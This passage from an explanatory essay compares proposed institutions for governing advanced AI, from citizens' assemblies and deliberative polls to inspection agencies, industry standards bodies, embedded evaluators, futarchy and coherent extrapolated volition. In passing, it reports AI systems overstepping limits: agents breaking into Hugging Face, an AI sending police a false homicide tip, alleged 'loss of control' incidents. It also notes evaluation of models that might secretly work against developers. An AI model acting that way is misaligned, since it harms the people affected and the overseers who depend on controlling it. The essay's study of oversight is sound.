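Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could ask for a release to be delayed until the company had met certain conditions. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of why a model failed could help attackers. But the committee could publish how many releases it has delayed, and for how long, without revealing such details.

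Publishing a safety committee's discussions might discourage its members from disagreeing. In 1993, members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that full transcripts of their meetings would become public after five years. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared meetings before and after that change and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. An AI company's safety committee could avoid much of this effect by publishing its decisions and keeping each member's remarks private.

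## Citizens' panels and opinion surveys

A mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot who study an issue, deliberate and make recommendations, can give people outside the AI companies a say. Organisers call these groups citizens' juries, citizens' assemblies or consensus conferences, depending mainly on their size and format. A lottery gives no advantage to people who are rich, famous or ambitious, but it doesn't favour knowledgeable people either, so a mini-public depends heavily on what its members learn while taking part.

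### How a mini-public works

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI over two weekends in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the organisers selected the panel. They wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 completed a questionnaire, and 177 said they were willing and available to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 people in a weighted lottery so that the panel would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views.

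Weighting corrects only for traits that the organisers measured. All 40 participants came from the 2.5% of invited people who were willing to spend two weekends discussing AI, and they may have differed from everybody else in other ways.

On the first day the participants agreed on rules for discussion. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works, and two members of the Swiss parliament talked about regulation and data security. The next day the participants heard from more experts and questioned them. Facilitators ran the small groups and used an exercise to make people notice who was talking most. The participants identified eight clusters of issues and narrowed them to five. On the last day they drafted proposals, voted where they disagreed, and edited the final wording on a screen everyone could see.

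The participants made 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. Another was for long-term research funding, with EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped build, given as examples. Salathé's briefing had covered Swiss AI initiatives, but he may not have influenced this proposal, because 57% of respondents to the pre-assembly questionnaire already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but people cannot easily notice what a briefing leaves out.

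The organisers presented the proposals as a basis for further debate, and their report mentions no promise by the Swiss government to respond.

### Consensus conferences in Denmark

Denmark connected its citizens' panels to parliament. The Danish Board of Technology, a public advisory body, held its first consensus conference in 1987. According to *Consensus Conferences*, members of parliament could request a conference several months before they had to debate a technology. The board appointed an oversight committee of experts and interested parties, prepared background information, and recruited 12 to 15 citizens.

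Citizens on Danish panels usually chose the questions that the experts had to answer. British organisers copied the method for a 1994 conference on plant biotechnology, for which 16 lay people spent two weekends preparing seven questions, according to Times Higher Education. Letting citizens choose the questions limits the organisers' control over the agenda, although the citizens still learn from the briefing what they could ask about.

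After the 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, the Danish parliament decided not to fund work on genetically engineered animals in a research programme. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, it decided against irradiating food, except for dry spices. The panels may have persuaded the politicians, or the politicians may already have favoured these decisions. A panel on genetically modified food, however, asked for very strict regulation rather than a complete ban, according to Participedia, a database of public participation.

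A parliament can stop funding the citizens' panels that advise it. The Danish Board of Technology ran more than 20 deliberative processes before the government ended the board's public role in 2011. A private foundation now continues the work.

### A jury of patients

In September 2022 a British citizens' jury considered whether there were any circumstances in which the government should consider changing the law to allow editing human embryos for serious genetic conditions. After four days the jurors voted yes by 17 to 4, according to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022). They attached 15 recommendations, such as allowing editing only when there was no alternative and making it available through public health services. Some of those who voted no were too worried about how society treats disabled people to support editing at present.

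All 21 jurors had personal experience of genetic disease, because the organisers wanted to know whether patients and their families were pressing for a change. The organisers chose 24 people from 95 eligible volunteers, filling half the places with people who had considered having embryos tested. Three of the 24 could not attend. The vote is therefore poor evidence of what the general public would think.

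Shared experience did not give everyone an equal voice. In *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report*, Curato, Parry and van Dijk (2023) observed that jurors from ethnic minorities raised unequal access to health care, but that it got little attention at the tables. Some of those jurors kept raising it, and one stuck blue notes on every draft recommendation that ignored diversity. The jurors eventually agreed that all of the recommendations should address diversity.

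The wording of the question also made it easy to vote yes. Someone who would accept editing only for one rare disease, and only after years of further debate, could still agree that a government should "consider" changing the law. The organisers told the jurors to assume that editing would work perfectly, so that they could concentrate on ethics. But deciding how reliable editing must be is partly an ethical question. Parents with no other way to have a healthy child might accept a 1% chance of a serious error that other people would find intolerable.

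Editing embryos for pregnancy is still illegal in Britain. Curato and colleagues said a briefing for policymakers was in preparation, but a student essay, *What’s the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?*, reported in September 2024 that none had appeared.

### Deliberative polls

A panel of 21 is too small to represent a country, even if its members are a random sample. If 60% of the population would favour a technology after studying it, about 17% of such panels would still have a majority against it.

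James Fishkin of Stanford University reduces this problem by using several hundred people. In his deliberative polls, researchers survey a random sample and then invite them to a meeting, usually over a weekend. Participants receive a briefing that people on different sides have checked. They talk in small groups with trained moderators and question experts who disagree. Then they answer the survey again in private.

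Opinions can change a great deal during deliberative polls. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies in Texas used them to consult their customers, and the average share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. Texas later became the leading American state for wind power, though state law, federal subsidies and falling costs also contributed. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Dallas. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%.

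Participants in Dallas moved closer together, whereas the like-minded groups in Colorado became more extreme. Fishkin's procedure could explain the difference. Random assignment puts people with opposing views in the same group, so they hear arguments from both sides, and moderators stop a few members from dominating. Participants don't have to agree on a verdict, and they answer privately, so they have less reason to conform. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues later examined 21 deliberative polls and found that polarisation within the small groups was neither routine nor strong. The polls combine all of these precautions, so it is hard to say which matters most. Convergence also doesn't prove that judgement has improved, since a misleading briefing could lead everyone to the same mistake.

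In 2017 South Korea used a version of the method to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned to scrap them but promised to follow the result. The 471 citizens who completed the process studied the issue for about a month and then met for three days. Their average score on eight factual questions rose from about three to about six. At the start, 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. By the end, 59.5% wanted to finish them and 40.5% wanted to stop, and Moon let construction resume.

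Among the Koreans who had an opinion at the start, about 57% already favoured finishing the reactors. The process doubled participants' knowledge and helped the undecided form an opinion. Individuals may have switched in both directions, but the overall balance hardly changed. A conventional poll would probably have produced the same answer, but it would have been much less likely to persuade the losing side or give Moon an acceptable reason for breaking his promise.

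President Emmanuel Macron of France made a similar promise to a citizens' convention on climate and largely failed to keep it. Ter-Minassian recounts that 150 citizens chosen by lot produced 149 proposals, which Macron had said would go "without a filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into force. The 2021 law that resulted weakened several of the main ones. Everyone could see whether Moon had kept his word because he had to answer only one yes-or-no question, but a government with 149 proposals can adopt the easy ones and claim to have listened.

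### Whom the public wants to decide about AI

Surveys reach many more people than mini-publics do, but respondents usually answer without studying the subject. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) and Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle's *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026) both report American surveys. The table compares them with the questionnaire that EPFL sent before its assembly.

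| Survey | Wording | Most popular answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette: 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | "Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI" | International scientific organisations, national regulators, independent scientific organisations, then AI companies |
| Sargent and colleagues: 2,000 US adults, March and April 2025 | "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" (increasingly capable AI systems) | "None of the above", then partnerships between countries or between government and business |
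| EPFL AI Center: 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | "Who should bear the primary responsibility for the governance of AI and its impacts?" | Swiss government (31%), don't know (27%), independent oversight bodies (17%) |

The wording of the survey question matters, because someone might trust a company to operate an AI system but not to decide whether anyone should build it. Sargent and colleagues interpret "None of the above" as meaning no opinion, but it could also express distrust of every option listed. The list did not include a panel of citizens.

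The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the Bryson Gillette survey in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The paper reports that around half of respondents favoured one of the two kinds of scientific organisation, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause. Regulating AI "like software" was even more popular than the pause, although companies can sell most software without any official test. More than a third of respondents must therefore have supported both heavy regulation and regulation like software. People who agree with so many options may not have firm views on any of them.

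Surveys in 2026 found strong demand for AI regulation but showed less about who the public thinks should make the decisions. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place.

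Americans seem to like public involvement in principle without making it a priority. In a 2020 survey described in Nextgov's *Experts alone can’t handle AI*, 64.6% agreed that the public should have a say in how society applies science and technology. But Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that community input ranked well below trust and accountability among people's priorities for AI. Fathom, itself a nonprofit, also reports that people trusted independent experts and nonprofits most to ensure safeguards.

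Public support for involving citizens makes a decision easier to enforce and partly answers Estlund's question about what makes someone boss, but even unanimous support would not show that involving them improves decisions. The bioethicist Alessandro Blasimme, quoted in *Malleable Morality*, says that "only inclusive deliberation can confer democratic legitimacy" on decisions that could affect humanity's future. He could be right even if a committee of experts would have made a safer choice. To test whether citizens improve decisions, researchers would have to give the same questions to panels with and without them and judge the answers by a standard fixed in advance.

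### Landemore's case for citizens' judgement

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues that including ordinary citizens makes decisions better as well as fairer. In *Democratic Reason* (2013) she relied partly on Hong and Page's claim that a diverse group can beat a group of the ablest people. She thinks it is safer to include many people than a few clever ones, because nobody knows in advance which point of view will help with a complicated question.

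Thompson's criticism of Hong and Page's theorem weakens the mathematical support for this view, but diversity can still help simply because people know different things. The British jurors knew what it was like to live with a genetic disease or care for someone who had one, and a panel of geneticists might not. This argument is strongest for questions about how a technology affects people's lives and weakest for questions such as whether a model can escape from a test.

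In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a three-stage plan for setting principles for AI with public input. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology and what it should never do, and produce a draft statement of principles within months. People would then discuss the principles online, helped by AI facilitators. If time allowed, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly that could amend or replace the draft. The principles would have no legal force, but Landemore hopes they would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

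Landemore also offers some evidence that public input can improve a product. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans. The model they trained on these principles was less biased in some areas than one trained on principles written by Anthropic's staff. This is a rare direct comparison, but bias is only one measure of quality. The participants proposed and voted on statements online, so the result is weak evidence about panels that study and deliberate.

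### Difficulty, secrecy and speed

The most obvious objection to Landemore's view is that AI is too technical for randomly chosen people. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* responds that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure. In an emergency, officials would have to act, but within limits that an assembly had helped to set in advance.

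This division works less well when experts disagree about the size of a risk, because a panel must decide whom to believe before it can apply its values. The panel could instead say what it would want done under each estimate, but officials would still have to choose one.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A panel that reviews a dangerous model may need to see details that could help attackers. If each of 40 members had a 1% chance of leaking them, there would be a 33% chance that at least one did. Organisers could vet the members, but then the panel would no longer be an ordinary cross-section of the public. They could also show the panel only a summary, but then the panel would depend on whoever wrote it, as OpenAI's safety committee depends largely on the company's staff.

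Citizens' assemblies are too slow for some decisions. The American government restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch, and no assembly could have met in that time. South Korea's process took about three months, during which the government halted construction of the reactors. A pause that long could use up most of a leading AI developer's roughly four-month lead over open-weight models. Landemore accepts that careful deliberation may be too slow, which is why she wants to begin with chatbots.

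### Who writes the briefing

Starting with chatbots would give AI companies a great deal of power over the result, because they would run the consultation and their models would turn millions of answers into a few principles. Landemore admits that the models are not neutral. She cites an investigation by The Economist which found that the answers of 25 leading models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries compared. She suggests having several models debate to create a record of their disagreements, but acknowledges that a few companies would still control all of them.

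Organisers of smaller panels have similar power, because they choose the question, the experts and the assumptions. Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020) proposed a global citizens' assembly on genome editing, with an advisory committee drawn from the relevant interests and fields of expertise to keep the information balanced. The committee would guard against the most obvious bias, but its members could still share an assumption that none of them thought to question. Some members of France's climate convention felt that experts were steering them, although the organisers had appointed a governance committee.

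Organisers could measure how much the briefings influence a panel by giving the same question to two randomly chosen panels, each briefed by a rival team. If the panels reached opposite conclusions, a government would know that those conclusions mostly reflected the briefings.

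## Proposed institutions, judged by the evidence

Citizens' panels depend on whoever briefs them, and most can only give advice. AI companies, governments and philosophers have proposed other institutions that would have better information, more power or less need for wise members. Most of these have not been set up, so the best evidence about them often comes from older bodies that work in similar ways.

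### An inspection agency

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders proposed an international authority over the most powerful AI projects. They compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The authority would cover any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. It would focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

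They did not say who would run it. At the IAEA, the member states elect 22 of the 35 governments on the board, and the outgoing board picks the other 13, mainly for their nuclear technology. The board appoints a director general for four years, with the member states' approval. If the board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a punishment.

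This design partly answers the scarcity objection, because inspectors need accurate measurements more than wisdom. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors check whether a country can account for what it has. They have been better at detecting violations than governments have been at stopping them. In 1992 the IAEA's samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea expelled the inspectors ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. Before 1991, though, inspectors in Iraq mostly visited sites the government had declared, and they missed a large secret weapons programme.

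AI has no equivalent of the 8 kilograms. Computing power is the usual substitute, because large data centres are hard to hide. However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by the philosopher William MacAskill, estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold with 1/81 of the computing power after four years. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting more projects, or it would miss models as dangerous as those it was set up to control. Copying a finished model also leaves nothing missing for inspectors to find. The agency would therefore be most useful for controlling the largest new projects, and least useful for controlling older abilities that have already spread.

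### A joint project

Altman and his colleagues also suggested that major governments set up a single project that many existing AI projects would join. (Their alternative was an agreed limit on how fast AI capabilities could grow each year.) Governments would make the decisions, presumably through delegates they could replace. They would not need to inspect anyone, because they would own the models and employ the staff. If every capable country took part, the project would have no competitor to race against, and nobody outside it could act alone.

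Britain's part in the Manhattan Project shows how fragile such a partnership can be. In 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed that neither country would use the atomic bomb against a third country without the other's consent, and British scientists went to Los Alamos to help build it. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members knew nothing about the agreement, passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. A joint AI project could break up in the same way once it had made something valuable, and the departing members would take their knowledge with them.

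A single project would also have no independent rival to notice its mistakes. Its managers could partly make up for this by having several safety teams examine each model without conferring, since Navajas and colleagues found that averaging the answers of separate groups cancelled much of their error. But the teams would still share an employer. Whoever controlled the project might also become more powerful than any government that had agreed to it.

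### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which informs governments but makes no decisions for them. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. They review existing research and write an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

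No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. This rule could reduce members' shared errors. If the correlation between any two members' errors is 0.3, the 40 members are equivalent to only about 3.1 independent ones, but if broad recruitment lowers the correlation to 0.1, they are equivalent to about 8.2. The improvement may be smaller in practice, since experts on different continents read many of the same papers.

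The panel avoids Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss, because it gives no orders. But it can learn about an unreleased model only what the developer chooses to publish, and a year between reports is a long time when Anthropic released Mythos Preview and Fable 5 only two months apart. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, the government with the most power over the leading AI companies, cast one of the two votes against.

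### A standards authority run by AI companies

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for a government-backed American standards body for the most advanced AI. He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on a standards body with the other two companies. By then the plan no longer included government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and the three companies hoped to launch the body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA),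 by early 2027.

李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives more details. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, define what the companies' voluntary promises require in practice, and accredit auditors. The organisers were considering former officials from the Trump and Biden administrations to lead it. Their possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, who already sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The organisers had not decided how companies would become members or whether SAFA would test models itself, and nobody has announced who could dismiss its leaders.

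SAFA would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. The law requires American stockbrokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion puts them out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. People from outside the industry outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. Even so, FINRA and its predecessor failed to detect the huge fraud run by Bernard Madoff, who had served on the predecessor's board of governors.

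Experience in other industries suggests that self-regulation needs a credible penalty. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a code that American chemical companies adopted after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members faced no penalties for breaking the code, and they improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies that had not joined.

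American nuclear operators did better with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The institute inspects plants and tells the assembled chief executives how each company is doing. In 1987 the government shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty, and the next year the institute's criticism helped force out the owner's top executives. The institute could rely on a regulator that could close plants, and each company knew that another accident would hurt them all. AI companies also share a reputation, but no American agency licenses their models as the government licenses reactors.

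Critics fear that SAFA would act as a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to limit competition. Its founders would help write the tests that their rivals had to pass. If meeting the standards cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million would spend half. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA could shut out developers of open-source models. Meta and many of those developers would not face its first assessments, but they could come under its rules later if their models became capable enough.

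American law dealt with a similar problem in 1963, when the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private telephone lines to two outside brokerage firms without giving the firms a reason or a hearing. SAFA could reduce the danger by giving reasons for its decisions and allowing appeals to somebody independent. Outsiders could also check whether its rules ever delay a founder's own model. If they delay only newcomers, the charge is probably fair.

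### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Engineers monitor a company's models during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure staff fix any problems. The accord does not create a government auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company can largely choose who checks it.

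Several layers of competent people could make up for a lack of exceptionally wise ones. If four layers each independently missed 20% of serious problems, only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, would get past all of them. But the layers share information, so their misses aren't independent. If 10% of problems never appear in the company's monitoring, and every other layer works from those records, at least 10% will get through however many layers there are.

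A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may also get a lenient one. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In their 2013 results, auditors working under the usual rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Measuring smoke is much easier than detecting deception in an AI model, but the auditors' incentives are similar. AI companies could pay into a fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

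The government soon wanted more than voluntary promises. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that Anthropic disclosed a false homicide tip its AI had sent to the Philadelphia police. Trump's Super Intelligence Force then told AI companies that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". That statement does not establish that the force could punish a company that refused.

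ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". A court can issue binding orders, but usually only after harm has occurred, and often years later.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would have no power to stop a release, but they could tell each company's board and the public what they found.

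On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that study AI safety.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with limits on which employees they can talk to freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
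| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, and no published results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These terms do not yet meet Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the agreements but pointed out that none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI replied to NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships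 and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work. Transluce already plans a broader assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the pledge, though late.

The evaluators' independence is harder to judge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that they are not independent, because OpenAI controls much of what they see and whom they meet. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's published terms support part of the criticism. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. However, Transluce accepts no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee. Apollo's agreement does not let OpenAI remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. These conditions are better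 than those the auditors in Gujarat had under the usual rules, but evaluators who hope to be invited back still have a reason to be lenient.

Restricting evaluators' conversations with employees can hide a problem even if everyone is honest. Suppose three of the 60 people who worked on a model know about a serious fault. If evaluators talk to ten of the 60 at random, they have a 43% chance of meeting at least one of the three. If they talk to 30, the chance rises to 88%. A company that chose the ten itself could lower the chance to zero. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees, but this helps only if they know whom to ask for.

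*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix faults before evaluators publish them. This delay is normal in computer security and stops attackers from exploiting unrepaired faults. But if a model is about to be released, the safety committee needs to hear about the fault at once, whatever the public hears later. Transluce can take its concerns directly to the committee.

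### Letting traders choose policies

Evaluators give decision-makers better facts but leave the decision to them. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, would hand much of it to a betting market. He circulated this idea, which he calls futarchy, for over a decade before publishing "Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?" in 2013. Voters elect representatives, who define a measure of national welfare. Traders then bet on how each proposed policy would affect it. If market prices clearly indicate that a policy would increase welfare, the policy becomes law.

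Suppose the welfare measure runs from 0 to 100, and somebody proposes delaying a new AI model for a year. Traders buy and sell two contracts that will each pay a dollar per point on the measure at a later date. One contract counts only if the delay happens and the other only if it doesn't, and traders get their money back on the one that doesn't count. If the price is $64 with the delay and $61 without it, the delay goes ahead.

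Futarchy answers the scarcity objection without requiring anyone to identify the wise. People who think they know something can bet on it, and those who are often wrong lose money and influence. It also avoids much of the dilution objection, because traders don't have to agree on a text or contradict a famous chair in person. In a laboratory experiment that Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published in 2006, traders with an incentive to distort prices failed to make them less accurate. The other traders expected the manipulation and traded against it. This is evidence against the concern that rich people could buy the policy they want.

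The main objection is that prices can reflect what a decision reveals instead of what it causes. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, with these effects on welfare.

| | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 80 | 75 |
| Dangerous model | 20 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 62.5 |

A government that does not know which kind of model it is dealing with should delay. But suppose traders expect officials to find out before they act, and to delay only a dangerous model. The contract for delay will then trade at $50 and the contract for release at $80, so release will appear to be the better choice. Hanson's remedies include letting well-informed insiders trade and deciding a few cases at random, so that the decision no longer indicates whether the model is dangerous, but few people would accept a lottery over whether to release a dangerous model.

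Futarchy also misprices the risk of extinction. Suppose releasing the model leads to a welfare of 90 if humanity survives, but has a 10% chance of causing extinction, which counts as zero. Delaying release avoids that risk and leads to a welfare of 85. Release is worth only 81 on average, so delay is better. But traders can't spend their winnings after extinction, so they will ignore that possibility and price release at about $90. Futarchy is therefore least reliable for the decisions that worry people most. It could still help with smaller questions that can be settled within a few years, such as whether a reporting rule would reduce break-ins.

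Public acceptance would also be difficult to win. In 2003 the US Defense Department cancelled a planned forecasting market on the Middle East that Hanson had helped to design, a day after two senators attacked it as betting on terrorism.

### AI advisers

AI itself might make good judgement easier to obtain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice on decisions before they are urgently needed. It argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while people would think and hold meetings at the same speed as before. If the 1962 Cuban missile crisis had moved ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

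Such tools leave authority with whoever already has it. They could reduce dilution in committees with hidden profiles, because an AI system that read every member's file could circulate facts that only one person knew. They can also help people agree. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on an AI mediator that read the opinions of small groups in Britain and drafted statements that all members might support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But a statement that everyone likes can still be wrong, and if thousands of committees used the same mediator, its developer might influence them all at once.

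A good record on questions that are soon settled would not show that an AI adviser's long-term advice was sound, and the same is true of human forecasters. The record would be even weaker evidence if the AI could tell the two kinds of question apart and had a reason to mislead. Using AI to check AI already has practical problems. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, outside investigators had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said that their AI agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

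One promising method is to have two AI systems argue against each other while a person judges. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some protection against lies. In a debate about whether to release a model, there would be no such text to check claims against. The two systems should be different models, since copies tend to make the same mistakes.

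### The long reflection

Some choices, such as whether to replace human beings with digital minds or how to divide up other star systems, may be too large to entrust to any available adviser. Toby Ord and William MacAskill would postpone them. Both have described a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future to aim for. People everywhere, rather than a committee, would look for the answer by arguing, experimenting and changing their minds, and nobody would take an irreversible step in the meantime.

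The long reflection answers the scarcity objection by giving people time to become wiser. It also reduces dilution, because different societies could explore different ideas without compromising on one. But somebody would have to stop people who did not want to wait. In 2021 Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea", partly because he thought it would need a world government strong enough to prevent any large change. Such a government might never give up its power, and the people who ran it could decide that the reflection had reached whatever conclusion suited them.

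MacAskill partly accepts this problem. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to make some institutions permanent to prevent anyone from making their own values permanent. He also treats the full long reflection as an ideal and thinks it is more realistic to aim for a world that keeps many moral and political options open.

The arrangement would have to be extremely stable. If it had a one in 1,000 chance of collapsing in any year, for example through a war or a coup, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. To have a 90% chance, it would need an annual risk of about one in 10,000. Few governments have lasted close to 1,000 years. A shorter pause would be easier to maintain, but people would have less time to become wiser.

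### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI safety, suggested that a superintelligent AI could do the reflecting for us by predicting what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would act where these predicted wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Yudkowsky called this coherent extrapolated volition. Everyone's wishes would count, so in principle nobody would need to fight over whose values the AI should have. He later called his account obsolete in places, but it is still the best-known version of the idea.

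No committee would have to be wise, because the wisdom would come from improved versions of everyone. But nobody knows how to build such a system or whether people's improved wishes would agree. The result might also depend on how the AI improved them. A religious person might become a sceptic if they read philosophy first, or a more thoughtful believer if they first spent years in a monastery, and either could count as knowing more.

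The result would also be very hard to check. If the AI said that our wiser selves would want something that appals us, we could not tell whether it had made a mistake or understood us better than we understand ourselves. Plato's philosopher rulers posed the same problem. Yudkowsky considered letting a "last judge" see the expected result and veto it, but not change it. This would protect against an obvious disaster, but somebody would have to choose the judge.

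The programmers would hold enormous power until the system was running, and afterwards too if they had secretly built it to favour themselves. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, gives a reason to worry about who would have that role. Barkett compares essays that Altman and Amodei published in 2024 and argues that both present advanced AI as inevitable and companies like theirs as indispensable to a good outcome. The comparison covers only two essays and does not measure whether readers believed them. But if governments postpone the largest decisions without deciding who controls AI in the meantime, the companies that build it will control it by default. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that agreements to share power may be possible only before AI has transformed the world, because people are more willing to share when they do not yet know who will win.

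### Comparing the proposals

The table applies the same five tests to each proposal. Independence means independence from the technology's developers, and reversibility means how easily people could correct the institution's mistakes or abolish it. For institutions that do not exist yet, the entries are estimates based on the evidence above.

| Proposal | Authority | Independence | Speed | Access to information | Reversibility |
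|---|---|---|---|---|---|
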